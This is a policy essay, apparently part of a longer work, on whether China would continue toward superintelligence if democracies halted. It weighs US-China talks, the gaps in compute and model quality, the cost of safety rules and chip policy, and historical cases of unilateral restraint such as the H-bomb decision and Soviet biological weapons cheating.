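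## Whether China would hold back and how much time a lead allows

The worth of a Chinese victory matters only if China would keep building after the democracies stopped, and could finish before they started again.

### What China says about control and what it pays for

In public, Chinese leaders are more eager than President Trump to talk about controlling AI. At the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi Jinping said China and the United States had the capability and the responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks. A safety framework that a Chinese standards committee published in 2024 lists among the possible long-term dangers AI that copies itself, seeks power and tries to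 take control from humans.

Requiring that AI stay under human control sets a condition on how to build it, which is far from a taboo on building it. Aschenbrenner would accept the same wording.

China's state plans are mostly about using AI. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI devices and agents through industry, science and public services, with adoption above 70% by 2027. The largest sums go to chips. The third round of the national chip fund, in 2024, was worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), while a national AI fund set up in 2025 had 60 billion yuan. A 2017 plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 but did not mention superintelligence.

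Scott Alexander describes China's strategy as "fast follow" in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a late 2025 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He says China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips. Until then, it accepts models a year or two behind America's, keeps the gap from growing by smuggling chips and stealing methods, and tries to win by being first to put AI into factories, robots, drones and missiles. Alexander infers that Chinese leaders do not really believe in superintelligence, because a government that did would not be so relaxed about coming second.

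Some Chinese companies do believe in superintelligence. Alexander names Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, as an exception, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the company's ultimate goal. But Chinese companies have less money than the American giants, so a comparable building programme would need state funding. Beijing could therefore stop such a project by refusing to fund it, or speed it up enormously by deciding to do so. The rapid progress of 2026 may already have changed some minds in Beijing.

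Some Chinese scientists have called for stricter limits on AI than their government has. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, several of them, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in proposing "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. A government that enforced this rule would block the fastest route to superintelligence. Neither China nor the United States has adopted it.

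### Chinese answers to the slowdown proposals

China's response to Amodei's September essay, which called for both a slowdown and tighter chip controls, was hostile. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). An editorial in the state-run Global Times said the essay was "packed with containment provisions targeting China".

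Experts quoted in the same newspaper doubted that anyone meant to slow down. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua on the American companies: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the warnings a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. In an interview for *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), Xin Qiang of Fudan University said that AI governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages".

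Global Times belongs to the Communist Party and chooses its experts accordingly, so these quotations are better evidence of the official line than of what Chinese specialists privately think. They also concern one plan, openly designed to preserve the American lead. Xin's complaint is Grieco's point about relative gains from the trailing state's side, since a state that is behind will suspect any rule that keeps it there. The complaint is weak evidence of how China would respond to an offer that didn't preserve the American lead.

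If the United States wants China's cooperation on safety while restricting its access to the best chips, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked on ABC7 Los Angeles, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" The 2025 Cairo Review essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* blames American export controls for blocking any international safety regime. Its author attended the closed meeting in Paris in February 2025 where China presented its own network of AI safety organizations, and thinks no set of rules can work without those organizations. That seems right, but the network's existence does not show whether Beijing would let it stop anything.

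### The September agreement and the November meetings

The US and Chinese governments began to discuss AI in their trade negotiations. On 20 September 2026, in Manhattan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials and kept chip controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). China's Commerce Ministry said that round included the first dialogue on AI (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

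After Xi's state visit later that week, each government published its own text of the agreement to set up an AI dialogue and an incident channel. The two texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match in substance, though the Chinese one calls the technology AI throughout. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

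Two months later, the incident channel was still mostly a plan. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Bessent expected the talks to cover the testing of new models and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary listed neither.

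The next exchange was due in November, but by the 17th the governments had not announced a date. The results made public that month came from the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen on the 19th. Trump told NBC they had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

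The next day, Bessent said more specifically that the leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go beyond Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In the ministry's account, Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence".

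The November meetings produced, at most, a rule about the use of force. A country could follow that rule, with an officer approving every strike, and still build superintelligence. The leaders expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December. George Chen, a consultant Ng (2026) interviewed for *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, thought the two sides might prefer to start with farm trade because it was easier than AI or chips and could build trust.

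### Why restraint is cheap to endorse from behind

China gives up little through Xi's statements, because a state that is behind usually gains from a joint halt. Alexander points out in a footnote that the United States is busy building AI while China is still developing chips. A treaty that stopped both from building AI would interrupt the American work but let China keep developing chips, so China would be better placed when the treaty ended. He thinks a fair treaty would have to wait five to ten years until China had finished developing its chips, restrict Chinese chip development too, or compensate the United States in some other way.

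By Kydd's standard, Xi's words don't show whether China fears superintelligence or merely wants time to catch up, since he would say the same things in either case. Better evidence would be a step that a government trying to catch up would refuse to take, such as letting foreign inspectors count the chips in its data centres or stopping one of its own labs when that lab was close to the frontier. China has not announced either step.

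China's domestic record is more informative, though ambiguous. Between 2020 and 2022, the Communist Party's campaign against technology companies helped cut their market value by more than a trillion dollars. Since 2023, companies have had to register chatbots with a regulator before offering them to the public. The party was protecting its own power and controlling speech. Still, a government that accepted such losses to control companies like Alibaba might accept some to avoid an AI it could not control.

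Self-interest can also make a promise more reliable. If a joint halt benefits China by holding back the United States, China has a reason to keep it, at least until it has caught up. This supports conditional restraint but not a halt by democracies alone, because China would then benefit from the American halt without giving anything in return. In his public statements in the autumn of 2026, Xi did not promise that China would follow a unilateral halt.

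Premise 3 of the objection is therefore probably true of AI in general. China would go on building models, chips and robots. It is less certain that China would go on to build superintelligence, because it is a fast follower, and an American halt would remove both the example it follows and much of its fear of being dominated. But a democracy could not safely count on China holding back, because Alibaba and DeepSeek have their own reasons to continue, and Beijing could see the halt as an opportunity to take the lead.

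### The gap in models and the gap in chips

Estimates of the American lead depend heavily on what they measure. Qi cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7%. She also quotes JPMorgan analysts, who wrote that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two open-weight Chinese models released in the summer, came close to the American frontier and were much cheaper to run, although the United States still led in capability.

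A 2.7% gap in test scores could mean that one model is a few weeks behind, or months behind if models already score near the maximum and the last few points are slow to gain. The comparison also covers only publicly available models, and American companies have stronger ones that they have not released. Estimates in months suggest a larger gap. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. The average is close to Amodei's figure of 6 to 12 months.

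The gap in computing capacity is much wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

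Horinger is only one site, and looking at it alone leaves out the restricted Nvidia chips smuggled into China and the foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent capacity. Comparing the two countries as a whole, Alexander put the American advantage at about tenfold in late 2025 and estimated that it was worth one to two years.

With a tenth of the computing power, Chinese labs should be one to two years behind, but most estimates put them closer. They may make better use of their chips, though Alexander finds no good evidence of that. American companies may use much of their capacity to serve customers rather than develop new models. Or Chinese labs may stay close by learning from American work, legally or not. How long a leader could safely wait depends partly on which explanation is right.

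### How long a halt could last

If the rival keeps its usual pace, a lead of *L* months lasts through a halt of *L* months. If the rival moves at *r* times its usual pace during the halt, the lead lasts *L*/*r* months. The table also shows how much of the lead remains after everyone on the leading side loses six weeks, the length of the delay Anthropic announced for its next model.

| Lead at the start | Left after a six-week delay | Halt that ends the lead if the rival keeps its pace | If it slows to half | If it speeds up by half |
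|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| 12 months | 10.6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 8 months |
| 24 months | 22.6 months | 24 months | 48 months | 16 months |

A six-week delay uses up nearly a quarter of a six-month lead but only about 6% of a two-year one. The table's figures assume the delay is a complete stop, which is much more severe than Anthropic's delay to a single training run.

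The slower pace in the table applies to a rival that relies on the leader's newest work. If Chinese labs already copy each American advance within weeks and lag only because they lack chips, an American halt would slow them at once. But a lab that is a year behind may still have a year of American papers and models to learn from, so it could keep its full speed until it caught up and slow down only afterwards. If it caught up in 12 months and then continued at half speed, an 18-month halt would leave it three months ahead, instead of the six it would gain at full speed. In that case, its dependence on copying would reduce its lead but would not delay its catching up.

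A rival might also speed up. Its government could increase funding once it saw a chance to win, and researchers whose projects had closed might move there. AI that helps with AI research would also speed up its work. If a rival 12 months behind doubled its speed after six months, it would catch up in three more, so the lead would last nine months instead of 12.

During a halt, the democracies could keep their chips and continue building data centres. They could then restart with more computing power than before and might win back some of the lost time, so a short halt may set them back less than the table indicates. But continued building would also make the halt look less sincere to the rival and create the problem of breakout.

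### What safety rules cost

Most proposed safety rules are much milder than a halt. Alexander examined California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law, which mainly require the largest companies to publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers, test for dangerous abilities and report the results. He guessed that the testing might cost a company $25 million, about 0.1% of the $25 billion or more it would take to train a model like GPT-6. People at AI labs told him that delay and complexity would raise the total to about 1%. He allowed another 1% for later requirements, such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips.

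With 2% less computing power, a country that could have trained a model 10 times as large as China's best could train one about 9.8 times as large. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of computing power is worth the same number of months, losing 2% shortens the lead by three to six days.

He also considers the objection that his estimate might be ten times too low and that ten such rules might accumulate. Ten rules that each added 10% would multiply the cost of training by 2.6 and cut a tenfold advantage to less than fourfold. The lead would shrink from 12–24 months to about 7–14 months. That is a large loss, but it assumes some pessimism and still leaves the United States ahead.

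Alexander argues that safety rules could even lengthen the lead. SB 53 makes companies disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. Modest rules might also prevent an accident that would prompt much harsher rules. He thinks rules on how businesses use AI, such as Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, matter more than safety rules in the contest with China, because they slow the adoption of AI across the economy, and adoption is where China hopes to win.

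His estimate is an answer to people who say that any safety law would lose the race, but not to the objection to a taboo, and he does not claim otherwise.

### Chips, theft and copying

Decisions about chips affect the lead far more than safety testing does. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. The next table uses his rate to convert the ratios between those additions into months of lead. The conversion is rough because new capacity is not the same as total capacity, but it lets readers compare the effects of chip policy and safety rules in months.

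| Situation | American advantage in computing power | Approximate lead |
|---|---|---|
| No smuggling to China | 31 times | 18–36 months |
| Smuggling at its usual rate | 10 times | 12–24 months |
| The same, with safety rules that cost 2% | 9.8 times | A few days less |
| Large American sales of advanced chips to China | About 2 times | 4–7 months |

On these figures, chip smuggling shortens the US lead by at least six months, and large chip sales to China would shorten it by at least eight. Alexander complains that some people who call safety laws a gift to China also support selling it chips. A government that wants more time to be careful could gain more by catching smugglers than by cutting safety tests.

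The worst case in the table has not happened. Washington now allows licensed sales of the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, but Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few while trying to develop their own, according to AsiaOne. In the same week, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", although he has an interest in saying his policy works. China's reluctance to buy also fits Alexander's view that it wants independence in chips whether or not America sells them.

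The Cairo Review argues that the controls have failed to stop companies such as DeepSeek from producing advanced models, cost the chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars, and made China more likely to move against Taiwan, where the best American chips are made. The claim about Taiwan is harder to dismiss than the first, which is only partly right. Chinese models have stayed close, but the difference between Horinger and Colossus 2 suggests that the controls, or China's own difficulties in making chips, have kept its computing capacity far behind.

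Distillation is a cheaper way to catch up. A developer sends a strong model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model to imitate the replies. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distill Claude and GPT. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies use the technique, as ABC7 Los Angeles reported.

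Distillation transfers only what the stronger model can already do, so it helps a rival catch up more than it helps it take the lead. A leader that paused could also prevent rivals from distilling its best models by keeping them private. American companies would lose sales if they did this, which may be why they have relied mainly on detecting and blocking suspicious accounts.

The theft of a model's weights is more serious. If spies copied the leader's best system on the first day of a halt, the lead would fall almost to zero, and a rival that kept its usual pace would be a year ahead after a year. With far fewer chips, the rival would probably move more slowly, and at a quarter of its usual pace it would be three months ahead. A government planning to hold back would therefore need to secure its models against theft first.

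Alexander expects China to be able to compete seriously with the United States in computing power by about 2035, and then probably to overtake it, because China has more factories and electricity and could make Huawei sell chips at little profit. If that is right, a secure US lead in chips could allow a halt of a year or two now, but a taboo meant to last for decades would need an agreement with China.

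### Other possible rivals

No other country is close to taking the lead. In a 2025 study of AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its data, China about 15%, and all other countries about 10%. Russia has capable mathematicians, but sanctions restrict its access to advanced chips. The United Arab Emirates has money, energy and plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, but the campus depends on American chips, which need US permission to export.

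The democracies also control the supply of the most advanced chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print them, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of them. If the democracies all kept a taboo on superintelligence, they could refuse to supply chips to any country that did not. China is the only likely rival with a large chip industry of its own, so premise 4 is in practice a claim about China.

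If the United States stopped without its allies, the lead might well pass to a friendly country. Britain and France have strong researchers, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. American companies could also move staff and money to any country willing to take them, and a Gulf state with a data-center campus under construction might offer them generous terms. Losing the lead to a friendly country would be easier to accept, but it would not make the technology any safer.

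The longer the leader stops, the more rivals could catch up. If better methods keep reducing the need for computing power at the rate Epoch AI estimated, a country with 7% of the leader's capacity could match the leader's last model after about two and a half years, though it would not yet have reached superintelligence.

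## Past cases in which one side held back and its rival did not

Governments have held back alone before, or seriously considered it, while a rival carried on. Although none of the weapons involved could improve itself or escape its makers' control, these cases help test premises 3 and 4 of the objection, because historians now know what the rival did, how long the other side took to notice, and whether the other side caught up.

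### Britain's battleships, 1906–1909

In December 1906 the Royal Navy completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship with ten heavy guns instead of the usual four. Germany did not start building its first ship of this type until the following summer. Britain's previous government had planned to order four a year, including battlecruisers, which were faster but more lightly armoured. The Liberals came to power in December 1905 and ordered fewer because they wanted money for social reform.

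| Year's programme | Original British plan | Britain ordered | Germany ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 1907 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 1908 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1909 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

Britain made part of this restraint conditional, offering to drop one of the 1907 ships if the powers agreed to limit armaments at that year's peace conference in The Hague. Germany refused to discuss the subject, so Britain built the ship. In 1908 Britain cut its orders again without getting anything in return.

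That spring the German parliament passed a law that cut a battleship's service life from 25 years to 20, so replacements fell due sooner and orders rose to four a year. Historians such as Volker Berghahn trace the law to the long-term plans of Admiral Tirpitz, the navy minister, and to German domestic politics. British cuts probably did not cause the German increase, but they did not prevent it.

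The law was public, so Britain knew about the larger programme at once. Britain found it much harder to tell how fast the German shipyards were working. In the autumn of 1908 the Admiralty received reports that German firms were collecting materials and starting ships ahead of schedule. In March 1909 British ministers warned Parliament that Germany might have 17 of the new ships by the spring of 1912, but it had only nine by then.

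In 1909 the Admiralty asked for six dreadnoughts, while ministers who wanted to save money offered four. After a public campaign with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", the government ordered eight. That brought the four-year total to 16, the number originally planned. Six of the eight carried larger guns than any earlier British dreadnought, so the delay brought a small benefit. When war came in 1914, Britain had about 29 dreadnoughts and Germany about 18.

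Britain could recover because a large warship took two to three years to build in either country, and British yards could build more at once. The democracies' advantage in computing power might likewise let them recover after a halt in AI development, if the rival still needed years to build superintelligence. The exaggerated forecast also shows that a government that has held back and then becomes alarmed may overestimate its rival and race harder than it needs to.

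### The scientists' advice on the hydrogen bomb

In the closest parallel to the dispute over superintelligence, the United States considered holding back and decided against it. In October 1949, a few weeks after the Americans detected the first Soviet atomic test, Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission proposed an intensive effort to build "the Super", a hydrogen bomb. It would get most of its energy from fusing light atoms and might be 1,000 times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. The commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war.

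In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) unanimously opposed an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb, although its members gave a determined programme a better than even chance of success within five years. They recommended making more material for atomic bombs and developing smaller ones for the battlefield, and they favoured research on using a little fusion to make atomic bombs more efficient. They advised a ban on only one kind of weapon, similar to the proposed ban on superintelligence.

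The members disagreed about whether the restraint should be conditional. Six, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment and wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced". They hoped the American example would help limit war. They argued that building an American super bomb would not stop the Soviet Union from building its own, and that the large American stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation.

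In a separate opinion, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". This is the language of taboo, but they also wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the United States could probably detect another country's test from outside that country, and could then retaliate with the atomic bombs it already had. Under their proposal, the United States could punish a violator without building the weapon itself.

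Even the majority's position was less absolute than it looked. Its members also wrote that mankind would be better off without a demonstration of the bomb "until the present climate of world opinion changes". According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer testified at a 1954 security hearing that the committee had told the commission its opposition could not be "unqualified and permanent". He then had to admit to signing the sentence containing the word "never".

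### Truman's decision

Three of the five commissioners opposed the bomb. Strauss, one of the other two, wrote in *Letter to President Harry S Truman* that it was "unwise to renounce, unilaterally, any weapon" an enemy could reasonably be expected to possess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff said that an American decision to abstain "will not prevent the development of such a weapon elsewhere", and that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the bomb if the United States did not. These arguments are premises 3 and 5 of the objection, applied to the bomb.

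Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, asked Oppenheimer and Conant why the Soviet Union would follow an American example of restraint. Neither ever gave a solid reason, according to McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, in The New York Review of Books (1982). Bundy also describes the seven-minute meeting on 31 January 1950 at which Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, his advisers nodded, and he said, "we have no choice".

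The table gives the main dates. A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT, and a kiloton is a thousandth of that.

| Date | Country | Event |
|---|---|---|
| June 1948 | Soviet Union | A second team of physicists, including Andrei Sakharov, joins the work on a hydrogen bomb |
| 31 January 1950 | United States | Truman announces that work on the bomb will continue |
| 26 February 1950 | Soviet Union | The government orders a one-megaton bomb for 1954 |
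| 1 November 1952 | United States | The "Mike" test releases about 10 megatons |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | A bomb with layers of fusion fuel releases about 400 kilotons |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | The "Bravo" test releases 15 megatons |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | A two-stage bomb releases more than a megaton |

In a two-stage bomb, an atomic explosion compresses and ignites a separate charge of fusion fuel, so designers can keep adding fuel to make larger explosions. Both American tests in the table used this method, but the Soviet bomb of August 1953 did not. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) points out that the Soviet bomb was still a serious weapon, with 20 times the power of the Nagasaki bomb. However, its design could not produce explosions of unlimited size. The American lead was therefore nine months if the 1953 bomb counts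 as a hydrogen bomb and three years if it does not.

### Whether Soviet leaders would have stopped

Sakharov designed the layered bomb and later became the Soviet Union's best-known dissident. In 1989 he wrote that Stalin and his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, already understood the hydrogen bomb's potential and would not have given it up. He believed they would have seen any American halt as a trick or a sign of stupidity or weakness, and rushed to exploit it. Gorelik (2020) quotes this judgement and agrees with it in *“Different minds” in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story*.

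Sakharov was a 28-year-old physicist in January 1950 and did not take part in Stalin's decisions, so he was inferring what the leaders thought. But the dates support him. Soviet scientists had been working on one design since 1946, and the government expanded the project a year and a half before Truman's announcement. The Independent likewise concluded, in a review of a book by the historian David Holloway, that Soviet research "was advancing under its own momentum".

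That momentum came partly from a mistake about the United States. In the spring of 1948, the spy Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a report on American ideas for the bomb. According to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, Soviet leaders took the report's detail as proof of an intensive American effort and strengthened their own, but American work on the bomb then had a low priority. The Soviet Union was trying to keep up with a crash programme that did not yet exist, which shows how a security dilemma can start a race.

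American decisions also affected how fast the Soviet Union worked. Goncharov, in *The Race Accelerates*, found in Russian archives that a Soviet committee met within four days of Truman's announcement to discuss speeding up the project. A month after the Mike test, Beria ordered the scientists to make every effort to finish. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, concludes that American moves influenced the direction and pace of the Soviet work. So although Sakharov was probably right that the Soviet Union would have continued, it might have done so more slowly.

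### What American restraint would have cost

Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice and the Soviet Union had ignored it. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he assumes the Americans would have kept improving their atomic bombs and started a crash programme for the Super as soon as they detected the Soviet test of August 1953.

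In York's worst plausible case, the Soviet Union would still have tested its two-stage bomb in November 1955. The Americans, with better computers than in 1950 and some experience of small fusion reactions, would have tested theirs between September 1955 and April 1956, at most a few months behind. Neither side could have built a large stock of weapons in that time, so York thinks the balance of power would not have changed. He thinks it more likely that the Soviet test would have come in 1957 or 1958, after the American one.

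This more likely case depends on how much the American tests helped Soviet designers. York suspected that radioactive debris from the Mike test gave them useful clues. Hirsch and Mathews (1990) developed the idea in *The H-Bomb* with help from Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at wartime Los Alamos. Bethe told them that a competent team could have worked out from the debris that the fusion fuel had been highly compressed, which was the key to the design.

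Later evidence from Russia went against this explanation. Drawing on Goncharov's research, Holloway concludes that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from Mike but did learn from Bravo. The size of that explosion convinced them that the Americans had an effective design, and they inferred that it had two stages because their own other approaches had failed. They worked out the method in March and April 1954. Goncharov also shows that they had started looking for a two-stage design in 1952 and had sketched one in January 1954. Without the American tests, they would probably have taken longer, but perhaps not as much longer as York supposed.

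Strauss later claimed that the United States would have been at the Soviet Union's mercy if it had waited. Given York's estimate, this is very unlikely. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had about a hundred. In November 1952 the United States had also tested a 500-kiloton atomic bomb, more powerful than the layered Soviet bomb. These weapons would have protected the United States while it caught up. People disagree about whether nuclear weapons would protect a democracy from a rival's superintelligence in the same way.

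The race also began before either side had a working design. Bethe wrote in 1952 that calculations done after Truman's decision had shown that the 1946 plan was wrong on every important point. Fuchs had given that plan to the Soviet Union, whose scientists did not abandon it until the end of 1953. Stealing a rival's ideas can therefore waste time, though a stolen AI model already works.

### The pledge that nobody put to the president

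Bundy agrees with Truman's decision on the question his advisers gave him, whether the United States should hold back alone. He accepts York's technical argument but thinks no president could have survived politically if the United States had held back and the Soviet Union had then appeared to break through.

Bundy complains that nobody gave Truman the alternative that Fermi and Rabi had proposed. Bundy would have turned their proposal into a ban on testing hydrogen bombs. Neither side could be sure its bomb worked without a test. Each could detect the other's tests from outside the other's borders, so the Soviet government would not have had to admit inspectors, which it always refused to do. American scientists could have continued their theoretical work under the ban.

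Secrecy was one reason the idea was not considered. The committee's members kept quiet about their report, while supporters of the bomb lobbied the Pentagon and Congress. Bundy also blames Truman's readiness to leave the details to advisers and the hostility between the two camps, which made a compromise harder to see. Such a ban had to come before the first successful test, so in early 1952 the engineer Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American science during the war, urged Acheson to delay the Mike test. By then Acheson thought the programme had too much support to stop.

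Sakharov and Bundy seem to disagree because they were considering different policies. Sakharov was thinking of an American halt with nothing asked in return, while Bundy wanted a bargain that the United States could leave if it detected a test. Bundy did not claim that Stalin would have accepted it. Stalin might have signed and cheated, but he would have needed a test, and on York's figures an American programme that started after the Soviet test of August 1953 would have finished within months of the Soviet programme. A conditional pledge would therefore have exposed the United States to little danger that it could not survive, with some chance of avoiding the weapon altogether.

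Such a pledge would be harder to make on superintelligence. Other countries could detect nuclear tests because they shook the ground and spread radioactive dust around the world, but a company can train and test an AI model inside a data centre without anyone outside noticing. The first hydrogen bomb test also left the other side years to respond, whereas the first working superintelligence would leave no time if Yudkowsky and Soares are right.

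### The test moratorium of 1958–1961

The nuclear powers later tried a pause in testing that depended on trust, because they had no inspectors and no signed agreement. President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October 1958, while negotiators in Geneva worked on a treaty, provided that the Soviet Union stopped too. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November and then stopped. Britain also joined the pause.

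At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume nuclear testing but would give notice first. Soviet leaders said they would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. It carried out more than 50 tests in just over two months, including one of about 50 megatons, which remains the largest man-made explosion.

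The Americans knew about the resumption at once because the Soviet government announced it, but they had missed the preparations, which must have taken months. The harm this breakout did to the United States depended on how ready the country was to resume its own testing. It carried out an underground test within about two weeks, but needed almost eight months to begin a large series of atmospheric tests, partly because the laboratories had let their preparations lapse.

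President Kennedy said in March 1962 that he had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". The Soviet Union had gained useful experience with large warheads, while the Americans had lost months of testing and felt deceived. But the United States still had about 22,000 nuclear warheads to the Soviet Union's 2,500, and it carried out dozens of atmospheric tests in 1962. By the time Kennedy tried restraint again in 1963, the United States had lost nothing that affected its security.

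The pause also showed that people can disagree about what they have promised to stop. During it, scientists at Los Alamos ran small underground experiments that produced tiny nuclear reactions. The US government did not count these as nuclear tests, and no foreign instrument could have detected them. Countries that agreed to stop work towards superintelligence would face similar arguments over small training runs and research just short of the limit.

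### Biological weapons after 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States, without asking any other country to do the same. The country ended a programme that had run since the Second World War and destroyed its stocks of anthrax and other agents over the next few years. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States then sponsored a treaty banning the weapons. The treaty opened for signature in 1972 and included no inspections.

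The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its own programme. From 1973 it built Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that claimed to do civilian research. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. They developed plague that resisted antibiotics, built plants able to make anthrax by the ton, and prepared smallpox for use as a weapon.

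American suspicions grew after April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists believed it. The scale of the programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. The deception had lasted well over 15 years because the work needed only laboratories and fermenters that looked much like an ordinary drug company's.

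Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement and assumed that the Americans were continuing in secret. Sakharov predicted the same reaction to an American halt on the hydrogen bomb. In the case of biological weapons, the Americans may have encouraged the suspicion. The historian and former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has suggested that American intelligence used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret biological programme, hoping to make the Soviet Union waste money.

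There is little evidence that giving up biological weapons hurt the United States militarily. Nixon's advisers had concluded that these weapons were slow and unpredictable, and that nuclear weapons would deter a biological attack on Americans. Nixon confirmed the decision in National Security Decision Memorandum 35, now declassified, which allowed research on vaccines and other defences to continue. The Soviet Union also got little political use from its advantage, since it could not threaten anyone with weapons it denied having.

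But American restraint did not protect Americans from Soviet biological weapons. They would have been badly prepared for an attack with smallpox or resistant plague, partly because they didn't know what Soviet scientists had made. A contagious agent released by accident could also have spread far beyond the Soviet Union. Continuing the American programme might have taught defenders more about such weapons, but it would not have removed the Soviet ones and would have added another possible source of accidents.

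The case is the strongest evidence that a determined government can cheat for years on an agreement that has no inspections. It is much weaker evidence that the cheater wins, because the United States had given up something it hardly needed. That also made the renunciation a poor signal by Kydd's standard, since a government seeking nuclear dominance could have made it too.

### The Soviet moratorium of 1985–1987

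In 1985 the Soviet Union was the side that held back. Its new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped nuclear tests on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join. He first promised a moratorium until the end of the year, then extended it several times.

President Reagan refused to join Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests. His officials said that the United States needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and to develop new ones, that the Soviet Union had stopped only after finishing a busy series of tests, and that the two countries could not adequately verify a ban. The United States carried out about two dozen tests during the moratorium. Most were not secret, and Gorbachev could see from the start that his example was not influencing Reagan. He let his scientists resume testing on 26 February 1987, after nearly 19 months.

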